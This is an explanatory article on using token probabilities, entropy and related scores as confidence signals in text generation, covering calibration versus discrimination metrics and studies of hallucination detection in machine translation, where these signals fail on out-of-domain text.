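# Token probability and entropy as confidence signals in text generation, and their failure on out-of-distribution inputs

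## Token probability, entropy and thresholds

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Builders of translation, summarisation and question-answering systems also use these probabilities to judge how far to trust the text. The system shows the output if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens it wrote, and otherwise holds it back or sends it to a person to check.

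Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them, and using them takes no reference answer or second model. But they only measure how likely each next token is, and a user wants to know whether a sentence is true or a translation is faithful. On text like the model's training data, high probability often goes with correct output. On other text it may not, and the model can write something badly wrong while giving every token a high probability. Experiments measure how often this happens, using a few scores and a couple of ways of grading them.

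### From raw scores to probabilities

The final layer of the model produces one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers, the logits, can be negative, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Developers use this kind of scaling to make output more or less varied, dividing the logits by a number called the temperature, so two confidence scores are comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature.

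Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot show that every candidate token was a poor one. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025), a paper on withholding low-confidence answers, also argues that projecting the model's internal state onto a vocabulary compresses it, and that the softmax may then blur fine differences that the state contained.

An output is a sequence of such choices. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the input x and on the tokens before it:

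pₜ = P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Malinin and Gales, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), distinguish token-level from sequence-level uncertainty. The model outputs a complete distribution over the next token, but the distribution over sequences is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of twenty tokens. Researchers can estimate sequence-level uncertainty from a handful of sampled outputs, but this requires running the model several times. The scores that need less compute all start with token-level values and combine them into a score for the sequence.

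### Scores for a single token

Token probability, pₜ, is the probability of the token that the model wrote. Maximum softmax probability is the largest value in the distribution, whether or not the model wrote that token. The two are equal in greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, but they can differ when it samples. In classification, maximum softmax probability is the standard baseline for methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026).

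Both scores ignore what happens to the rest of the probability. The gap between the top two tokens takes in the runner-up. Token entropy takes in everything:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is greatest when all tokens are equally likely, at about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

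Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens at one position, and 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to four tokens at another. In the first distribution, the leading token contributes 0.36 bits of entropy and the other token 0.52, for a total of 0.88 bits. In the second, the leading token again contributes 0.36 bits and the other three together contribute 1.00, for a total of 1.36 bits.

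| Score | Formula | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest pᵢ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Top-two gap | largest pᵢ − second largest pᵢ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Token entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ | 0.88 bits | 1.36 bits |

Two positions can have the same maximum softmax probability even if one has all its remaining probability on a single token and the other spreads it over many. The first position has lower entropy, which indicates more certainty, but also a smaller gap between its top two tokens, which indicates less. Neither score is wrong, because the gap measures how close the second token is to the first, while entropy here reflects how widely the remaining probability is spread. A report that a model was confident therefore needs to name the score used.

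All of these scores describe the model's distribution over tokens, which may bear little relation to real-world probabilities. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. It answered heads all ten times, with an average entropy of 0.0002 bits on the five runs that did not mention fairness; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Asked to roll a die, it answered 4 every time, with an entropy of 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Every answer was valid, and ten runs per scenario is a small sample, but token entropy was a badly misleading measure of how random a coin flip is.

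### Scores for a span or a whole output

A user wants one number for an answer, or for the part of it that matters, such as a name or a date. The obvious candidate is the product of the token probabilities. In practice people work with its logarithm, the sequence log-probability, because long products become too small for a computer to store accurately:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log pₜ

The product has a defect that anyone can see by multiplying. Ten tokens at 0.9 give 0.35, and fifty tokens at 0.9 give 0.005, though the model was no less sure of any one of them. The usual remedy is to divide the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens n. Exponentiating that length-normalised value gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is the same quantity upside down, so that low means confident:

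perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log pₜ)

Kuhn and colleagues point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, so dividing by length assumes that longer outputs are, on the whole, no more uncertain than shorter ones. That may hold for two phrasings of one answer, but it looks doubtful when comparing a long biography with a short one, since the long one makes more claims and has more chances to get one wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length-normalisation an ad hoc but very widely used solution.

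Averaging can also hide a single low-probability token, which might be a wrong surname in an otherwise routine sentence. The table below compares four hypothetical outputs, two of which contain one such token.

| Output | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Minimum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 50 tokens at 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
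| 9 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.091 | 0.787 | 0.901 | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| 49 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

In the ten-token output, the weak token lowers the geometric mean to 0.787. In the fifty-token output, the same token has little effect, and judged by perplexity that output looks the most trustworthy of the four. The minimum token probability reveals the weak token in both. But a low probability need not mean an error, because the model may have chosen an unusual but good word. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* makes the same criticism of averages, since one rare word can lower the score of a sound answer. The minimum also depends on length, because a longer output is more likely to contain a low-probability token.

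Entropy can be summarized in the same ways, except that high values indicate doubt. One can take the mean over the output or the maximum at any position. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also compute the mean over only the first twenty tokens.

Length also has a subtler effect, because token probabilities drift within an output. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that average log-probabilities rise by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after position 20. Long answers therefore have an advantage over short ones even after length-normalisation, because they contain more of these high-probability late tokens. The opening tokens also had high probabilities, which the paper attributes to stock opening phrases that models learn. Neither the opening tokens nor the late ones have much bearing on whether the answer is right.

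Some researchers therefore weight the tokens unequally. TokenSAR, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes, removes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. The larger the change, the more weight the token gets. Other researchers select a few tokens from a chain of reasoning and multiply only their probabilities. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the product then depends on how many tokens the method selected, so a good result may be partly due to the count.

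### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties determine how good a confidence score is, and they are often confused. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts N outputs into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs nₖ in the bin:

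ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose 80 out of 100 answers are right. Score A is 0.80 for every answer. Score B is 0.30 for each right answer and 0.20 for each wrong one.

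| | Right answers (80) | Wrong answers (20) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors. A cut-off at 0.25 on Score B separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, even though its values are wildly inaccurate as probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy, like Score A, brings ECE to zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is also better for Score A, at 0.16 compared with 0.40 for Score B (lower is better).

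Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize ranking or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, which measures ranking, because many useful signals have arbitrary scales and should not be penalized for them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues for calibration because a model that inflated all its confidences by the same amount would keep its AUROC, but the numbers themselves would mean nothing to a user. Ranking is enough if a score is used only to withhold the worst tenth of outputs. Calibration also matters when somebody reads "90%" on a screen and acts on it, or when a fixed cut-off has to keep working as the questions change.

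A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones, or the reverse. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models write code for 1,711 programming problems and tested whether token scores could predict which programs would work. For Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python problems, length-normalised sequence probability was very well calibrated (ECE 0.015) but separated working programs from failing ones poorly (AUROC 0.580). Minimum token probability separated them better (AUROC 0.762), though its calibration was very poor (ECE 0.824).

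The excellent ECE on Python was probably luck, because Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the problems and the geometric mean of token probabilities tends to be around 0.9 or above for any fluent output. On SQL database queries, the same model was right only 45% of the time, and the score's ECE rose to 0.521. If the score was too high throughout, as seems likely, it averaged about 0.97 on SQL, which means that accuracy halved while the score, if anything, went up. The score's AUROC on SQL was 0.529, close to guessing. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax makes most tokens easy to predict whether or not the query is correct.

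Their results also offer evidence on how to aggregate token scores. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the minimum token certainty (entropy, rescaled so that higher means more certain) ranked programs better than the four other token-probability scores they tried. This fits the fact that one wrong operator can break a program, while an average over hundreds of routine tokens hides that operator's low certainty. Tests on code don't show whether the minimum works as well on prose, where a rare word is often harmless.

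An AUROC can also fall below 0.5, when the score ranks cases in the wrong order more often than not. Goel and colleagues planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and tested whether token scores could detect it. Maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 for the instruction-tuned models. For Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning switched on, the AUROC was 0.308, because traces with an error tended to have lower entropy than clean ones.

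### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Researchers call OOD inputs near-OOD or far-OOD depending on how much the source differs. For a translation system trained on news articles, tomorrow's news is in-distribution, parliamentary speeches would count as near-OOD, and strings of random characters would count as far-OOD. Medical leaflets fall somewhere between near-OOD and far-OOD, but there is no agreed way to measure exactly where.

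Much of this vocabulary developed in image classification, where it is easy to define which inputs are out-of-distribution because the experimenter chooses them and the contents of the training set are known. Gillis and Trappenberg list the common test pairs, including a classifier trained on the ten categories of photographs in CIFAR-10 and then tested on either the hundred different categories of CIFAR-100 or the house numbers of SVHN.

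Nobody can say the same of a language model trained on a large part of the web. Its developer may not publish the training data, which may contain the test questions or near copies of them. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) study models that read images as well as text. They concede that the models may have seen some of the questions in the study's 20 public datasets, and that they have little means of finding out. Training a general model a second time on a narrow task adds a complication, because a scientific abstract can then be very different from the summaries in the second training set and still resemble millions of pages in the first. Experimenters often use the narrow set as their reference because they know what it contains.

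AUROC can also measure how well uncertainty detects OOD inputs, with those inputs as the positive cases and the uncertainty measure as the score. This is different from measuring how well uncertainty predicts errors, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input well and make a mistake on a familiar one. It therefore helps to check which AUROC a paper reports.

A model can be uncertain for different reasons. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a sentence has several correct translations. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. Token entropy rises with either, so Gillis and Trappenberg caution that entropy alone can be a poor detector of out-of-distribution inputs.

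### Acting on the score

To act on a score, a system needs a confidence threshold. It accepts outputs that score above the threshold. For the rest, it can flag doubtful words for the reader, generate a new answer, or pass the question to a person or to a larger, more expensive model. Selective generation means showing an output only when its predicted quality is high enough and abstaining otherwise.

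Abstaining when confidence is low can raise accuracy, but it also withholds some correct answers. Suppose a system gets 80 answers out of 100 right, and a threshold withholds 20, of which 12 were wrong. Users now see 80 answers, 72 of them right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but they lose eight correct answers. A risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered, for every possible threshold. Bouchard and colleagues sensibly add that when a model is wrong most of the time, the remedy is a better model rather than filtering its output.

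Confidence scores can also be used to choose between models. Smith and Ferrie had several models answer each question and kept the answer with the best score, testing 34 confidence measures on 24 groups of models. Simple token-level scores often beat the best single model in the group. However, the best score depended on the dataset, the mix of models and even whether the models were told to answer briefly, and a bad combination did worse than the best single model. Smith and Ferrie recommend the method only when the system's operating conditions can be specified precisely, which is hard for anything open to the public.

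These methods require access to the model's log-probabilities, which open-weight models provide. LM-Polygraph, a software library for uncertainty estimation, restricts its entropy scores to such "white-box" models (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*). Commercial interfaces vary, and some return no probabilities. When Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests in 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position.

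The top 20 tokens are enough to calculate token probability and the top-two gap, but not exact entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails combine all tokens outside the top 20 into a single "other" token, while Bouchard and colleagues drop them and rescale the remaining probabilities. Toney-Wails and Wails expect to underestimate entropy only slightly, which must be right when the model is confident. But if the missing tokens hold 5% of the probability, spread evenly over a thousand candidates, combining them lowers the entropy by half a bit, more than the difference between the two distributions in the worked example. The error is largest when the distribution has a long, flat tail, which is one of the things entropy is meant to detect.

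## Translation: detecting hallucinations inside and outside the training domain

Translation systems sometimes hallucinate, producing a fluent sentence that has little or nothing to do with the input. A hallucination can do more harm than a clumsy translation because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't detect it. Translation is also convenient for testing token probabilities, since a bilingual person can check the output against the meaning of the source sentence. Length-normalised log-probability was one of the best hallucination detectors among those that need little computation when the text resembled the training data, but on text from other domains it did no better than guessing, and in one test it did worse.

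### German news, translated by a news model

Natural hallucinations are rare, so most early researchers provoked them by corrupting the input or the training data. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied natural ones. They trained a small model of 77 million parameters on two thirds of the 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs from the news task of WMT, a yearly translation competition. The model then translated the remaining third, about 1.3 million sentences after badly matched pairs were filtered out. Besides news, the data includes other web text, such as hotel descriptions. In one hallucination, the model translated a sentence about mobile phones as "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

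Guerreiro and colleagues ran a set of detectors over 1.3 million translations, too many to check by hand, and took the 250 that each detector scored worst, plus another 250 from its worst 5,000 or so. Two professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They judged 2,048 correct, found ordinary errors in 1,073, and classed 294 as hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly but not fully detached, and 86 were "oscillatory", meaning that they repeated words or phrases. The translators agreed closely on the fully detached and oscillatory cases but only moderately on the strongly detached ones.

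The detectors worked in very different ways:

- Length-normalised log-probability, with low values counting as suspicious.
- Disagreement between the translation and ten further attempts, made with random parts of the network switched off (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout).
- Odd attention patterns, such as many source words that the decoder hardly attended to.
- Simple counts of repeated phrases, or of one translation recurring for several different sources.
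- A classifier trained on artificially corrupted translations.
- COMET-QE, a separate model that estimates quality from the source and the translation.
- COMET and chrF, which compare the translation with a human reference and so cannot run on new text.

Log-probability was the best detector that needs no reference translation, and it did about as well as COMET, which uses one. The repeated-phrase count produced no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. COMET-QE detected ordinary errors well but hallucinations poorly. Keeping only the log-probability flags that COMET-QE also raised would have lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability caught.

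*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) measures this on the same translations, but counts 323 hallucinations rather than 294, and correspondingly fewer ordinary errors. Besides AUROC, it reports precision at 90% recall, the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is loose enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

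| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised log-probability | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| COMET, with a reference | 0.834 | 19.2% | 0.877 | 12.6% |

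ALTI+ estimates how much the source sentence contributes to each output token, rather than the words the model has already written. LaBSE is a separate model that maps sentences from different languages into one vector space, where a source and its translation should be close together.

Although log-probability reaches an AUROC of 0.830, a user who wanted to catch 90% of the hallucinations with it would have to flag about 2,100 of the 3,415 translations. Only 13.9% of those would be hallucinations, compared with 9.5% in the whole set. Some hallucinations are evidently hard to detect, which Dale and colleagues explain by the distribution of scores. Strongly detached translations form two groups, one with scores like those of full hallucinations and the other with scores like those of ordinary errors, which are similar to the scores of correct translations.

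These figures come from a set of translations selected using the detectors. A correct translation was included only if at least one detector flagged it, so the set has many difficult cases, and AUROC on everyday output would probably be higher. Hallucinations that no detector flagged are unlikely to be in the set, so the number of confident hallucinations the model produced is unknown. The results also come from only one well-resourced language pair and one small model.

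### Repairing what the detector flags

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested a way to correct flagged translations. They took 200 translations flagged by log-probability, had the model generate ten alternatives for each with Monte Carlo dropout, and used COMET-QE to select the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third of its original level. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, which matters because a detector with so many false alarms is usable only if they do little harm.

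COMET-QE detected hallucinations badly, but here it only had to pick the best of ten translations of one sentence. Detection requires ranking translations of different sentences by how severe their errors are. Log-probability could also pick among the ten, with slightly worse results.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations happen by chance during generation, because a slightly altered copy of the same model usually translates the sentence properly. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. The 118 fully detached cases contained only 44 different translations. Four of these were exact copies of translations in the training data, and the others contained long strings that occur often in it, which suggests that the model had in some sense memorised them.

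Guerreiro and colleagues recommend computing the threshold on clean text from the training domain. They flagged roughly the lowest 0.4% of scores and found that 10,000 sentences were enough to locate the cut-off. This is sensible for a system that will keep translating the same kind of text, but it bases the threshold on scores from the text the model handles best.

### Good translations with low scores

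A third of the flagged translations in the repair experiment were correct, so low probability has causes other than error. One is data uncertainty. If a model divides its probability evenly among four good translations, each gets at most 0.25, however accurately the model has encoded the source.

Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, borrow a remedy from ecology. Ecologists who measure the diversity of a habitat may want to count two closely related beetles as less diverse than a beetle and a bird. The same formula can count two paraphrases as less diverse than two conflicting translations:

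H_S = −Σᵢ p(yᵢ) log ( Σⱼ p(yⱼ) S(yᵢ, yⱼ) )

S measures the similarity between two translations on a scale from 0 to 1, and every translation has similarity 1 to itself. Ordinary entropy uses the logarithm of each translation's probability. This formula instead uses the logarithm of the translation's average similarity to everything the model might have written. If different translations always have similarity 0, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy.

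Four translations with a probability of 0.25 each have an ordinary entropy of 2 bits. If they form two pairs of perfect paraphrases with nothing in common between the pairs, the average similarity is 0.5 and the entropy falls to 1 bit. If all four mean nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two, the average similarity is 0.85 and the entropy is only 0.23 bits.

Nobody can list every possible translation, so Cheng and Vlachos sampled 128 for each source sentence and compared their meanings with a sentence-embedding model. Raw similarities between samples often exceeded 0.8, which made good translations hard to distinguish from bad ones, so they raised each similarity to a power tuned on separate data. The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between each score and translation quality, as estimated by the CometKiwi model, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no correlation.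 Surprisal is negative log-probability.

| Score | English-German | Estonian-English | Nepali-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token surprisal of the output | 0.352 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Mean token entropy of the output | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.242 |
| Mean token surprisal over 128 samples | 0.315 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, untuned | 0.304 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, tuned | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.676 |

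The tuned score is clearly the best, but only part of its gain comes from similarity. For Estonian and Nepali, much of the gain came from using 128 samples instead of one output, without comparing their meanings. Adding similarity without tuning helped very little, and for English-German it hurt slightly. Tuning accounted for most of the remaining gain. A team that adopts the method therefore needs enough compute to generate many samples, a good similarity model for the target language, and some data to tune on.

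The right similarity measure also depends on what the user cares about. Cheng and Vlachos tested whether uncertainty could predict how many names from the reference a translation preserved. For Estonian-English, ordinary entropy and surprisal had correlations below 0.03. When S measured only the overlap in names, the correlation was 0.50.

### Cheaper corrections

Sampling 128 translations for every sentence takes a lot of compute. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, account for there being several valid wordings by using only the distribution that the model has already computed. They give an example from Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, translating spoken Vietnamese. Whisper spread its probability over many tokens where it wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes". But its probabilities were also low after "Some animals", where "such as", "like" and a comma would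 all have been fine.

BoostedProb identifies a group of dominant tokens at each position. It sorts the token probabilities from high to low and finds the last sharp drop, defined as a fall of more than 30% from one token to the next and of more than 0.005 in absolute terms. Every token above that drop is dominant. If the model wrote a dominant token, that token's score is the total probability of the group. Otherwise, its score is its own probability. Suppose the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and the rest tail off gradually from 0.02. The last sharp drop comes after the third token, so any of the three would score 0.90. The score for the output is the average over its tokens.

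Dinh and Niehues tested BoostedProb on 19 combinations of model, task and language, and report that its correlation with quality was on average 0.194 higher than that of raw probability. The averages in their results table, 0.268 for BoostedProb and 0.083 for raw probability, give a slightly smaller gain of 0.185. In the ten translation settings, the average correlation was 0.15 for raw probability, 0.30 for token entropy and 0.40 for BoostedProb, so entropy alone achieved more than half of BoostedProb's gain.

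Those comparisons measured quality with an automatic metric. The gains were smaller in a separate test against human ratings, in which one model scored the output of other systems. BoostedProb averaged 0.173 for English-German and 0.238 for Chinese-English, compared with 0.070 and 0.182 for raw probability. CometKiwi, which was trained on human ratings, reached 0.328 and 0.385.

BoostedProb adds up the probabilities of likely tokens without checking whether they mean the same thing, so it can give a wrong word a high score. If a model assigns "north" and "south" a probability of 0.45 each, both words score 0.90, though one of them is wrong. Similarity-sensitive entropy would catch this if its similarity model distinguished the two words. Dinh and Niehues also found that BoostedProb worsened results for very weak models, probably because it amplified their overconfidence. They did not test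 domain shift, but a model translating text unlike its training data may behave much like a weak one.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, measure confidence over whole sequences instead of single tokens. They collect the 100 best outputs with beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps the most probable. One of their scores is the probability of the best output divided by that of the k-th best, with k tuned for each task. A confident model should give its good outputs much higher probability than its average ones, even if it has several good ones. The other score, tail thinness, normalises the 100 probabilities to sum to one and then adds up their squares. It is 1 if one output has all the probability, 0.33 if three outputs share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. A model with three good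 translations therefore still scores lower than a model with one, but much higher than a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 100.

The results depended on the model. With BART, a small text-generation model that Flores and colleagues fine-tuned for each task, the correlation for Russian and English rose from 0.530 for average token probability to 0.779 for tail thinness. With Flan-T5, another small model, the correlation for German and English fell from 0.370 to 0.190. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether a score ranked translations correctly or backwards.

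### A medical translator outside medicine

These corrections all address scores that are too low, but when the input comes from an unfamiliar domain, a hallucination with a score that is too high is more dangerous. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-English models on medical text and tested them on medical text, IT manuals, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Native German speakers rated the translations for fluency and for adequacy, which is how well they preserve the meaning. Translations that were at least partly fluent but inadequate counted as hallucinations.

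The models hallucinated on 1–2% of medical sentences and on 33–35% of sentences from the other domains. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 58–59 to 10–11. The hallucinations often sounded like the training data. Given a verse of the Koran that warns against listening to those who deny the truth, one model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", a warning found on medicine packaging.

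To see how the model could produce such a sentence, Wang and Sennrich compared the correct reference translations of out-of-domain sources with distractors, which were random sentences of the same lengths from the medical test set. They fed both to the model as if it had written them, along with the out-of-domain source, and recorded the average token probability at each position. The model assigned clearly higher probability to the references only at the first few positions. After that, it gave the tokens of a random medical sentence about the same probability as those of the correct translation.

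### How a translation can drift

Wang and Sennrich's explanation is exposure bias, a mismatch between how a model trains and how it works in use. During standard training, the model predicts each token from the source and the correct preceding tokens, a procedure known as teacher forcing. In use, the preceding tokens are its own, and some may be wrong. The drift could then go as follows:

1. In training, the words so far are always right and often predict the next word well. After "Do not drive or use", a model of medical leaflets hardly needs the German to guess "machines". It can learn to lean on the English prefix, and training never punishes it for doing so.
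2. An unfamiliar source arrives. The model can extract little from it, so several openings look about equally plausible, and the model starts with a common one such as "Do not".
3. That opening becomes part of the prefix. The model has only ever trained on correct prefixes, so it has not learned to discount a wrong one.
4. The next token has to fit both the source and the prefix. The source is hard to use and the prefix resembles thousands of training sentences, so the prefix dominates.
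5. Each new token makes the prefix look more like a familiar sentence, and the following tokens become easier to predict. Their probabilities rise as the translation moves further from the source.

Averaging then hides the low-probability opening tokens. For example, a twelve-token hallucination with probabilities of 0.2 for the first two tokens and 0.9 for the other ten would have a geometric mean of 0.70. A faithful translation of the same unfamiliar sentence might have a probability of 0.6 at every token, and so a geometric mean of 0.60, because the vocabulary is strange to the model. A confidence threshold of 0.65 would accept the hallucination and reject the faithful translation. The minimum token probability would rank these two correctly, and Wang and Sennrich's comparison likewise suggests that most of the evidence of hallucination is in the opening tokens.

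The comparison with distractors shows that once an unrelated sentence is under way, the model barely penalises it for ignoring the source. But Wang and Sennrich supplied those sentences and did not record token probabilities while the model was producing its own hallucinations, so the rise in confidence in the last step is consistent with their data but was not observed. The distractors were also medical sentences, so their familiar English favoured them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since later positions showed a similar trend with medical references. With those references, however, the model gave the correct opening a much larger probability advantage, which would stop most hallucinations before they started.

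Widening the beam produced more hallucinations. A wider beam generally finds translations to which the model assigns a higher total probability, so this is evidence that the model's probabilities did not favour faithful translations.

| Training | Medical text, beam 4 | Other domains, beam 1 | Other domains, beam 4 | Other domains, beam 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 28% | 35% | 37% |
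| Standard, then minimum risk | not rated | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Standard with label smoothing | 1% | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk | not rated | 24% | 26% | 32% |

Label smoothing is a common training technique that discourages extreme probabilities. Minimum risk training is Wang and Sennrich's test of the cause. It makes the model produce candidate translations of its own, four per sentence here, and adjusts it to reduce their expected loss:

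risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here ỹ is a candidate, y is the reference, P is the candidate's probability after rescaling over the four, and Δ is one minus a smoothed BLEU score. The model now trains on its own prefixes, including bad ones, and is penalized for candidates that depart from the source. Hallucinations in the other domains fell from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. The probability gap between references and distractors also widened. Quality on medical text hardly changed, which fits the idea that exposure bias does the most harm under domain shift.

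The experiment supports exposure bias as a partial cause of hallucination, since the best model still hallucinated on about a quarter of out-of-domain sentences. Some of the improvement could also have come from another feature of minimum risk training, which, unlike standard training, rewards whole translations for resembling the reference.

### Does the model stop using the source?

If the drift explanation is right, the source should contribute less to a hallucination than to a normal translation. Dale and colleagues found this on the German news data, where low source contribution detected fully detached hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.987. The signal was much weaker when they included partial hallucinations.

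In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) provoked hallucinations in an English-Chinese model by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a random token, and compared 2,200 hallucinations with the model's translations of the clean sentences. They found, by contrast, that the source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations. The hallucinations differed in the pattern of this contribution, which came from a few source words, mostly near the beginning, and stayed nearly the same from one output token to the next, whereas in a normal translation it moves through the sentence.

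The two studies used different attribution methods and different kinds of hallucination, and either difference could explain their conflicting results. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier evidence for low source contribution came from feeding models random prefixes, which may not behave like the hallucinations that models write themselves. The same doubt applies to Wang and Sennrich's distractors. A model that relies on only two or three source words is still using the source to some extent, though it could still write a fluent and irrelevant sentence. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, detect hallucinations without addressing their cause. Their detector measures how far the model's attention to the source departs from the attention patterns of good translations, and it beat all earlier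 detectors that use only the translation model.

### Probability as a detector outside the domain

Xu and colleagues also tested WMT-trained models outside their training domain. They applied the German-English model to European Union legislation and the English-Chinese model to transcripts of TED talks. Bilingual annotators found 189 hallucinations in 423 translations of the legislation and 111 in 408 translations of the talks. The table compares the results with those for German news.

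| Detector (AUROC) | German news | German legislation | English talks into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model's own probability | 0.830 | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| Sentence similarity (LASER) | 0.794 | 0.895 | 0.753 |

On the talks, the model's probability was no better than guessing at detecting hallucinations. On the legislation it was worse than guessing, giving a randomly chosen hallucination a lower probability than a randomly chosen other translation only 38% of the time. When Xu and colleagues read through the cases, they found low probabilities on faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities on hallucinations made of common words, the same reversal as in the twelve-token example.

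The thresholds, which Xu and colleagues had set using artificially provoked hallucinations, also failed. On the legislation, the probability threshold caught 3.4% of the hallucinations. On the talks, it caught 92%, but only 35% of the translations it flagged were hallucinations, compared with 27% of all translations.

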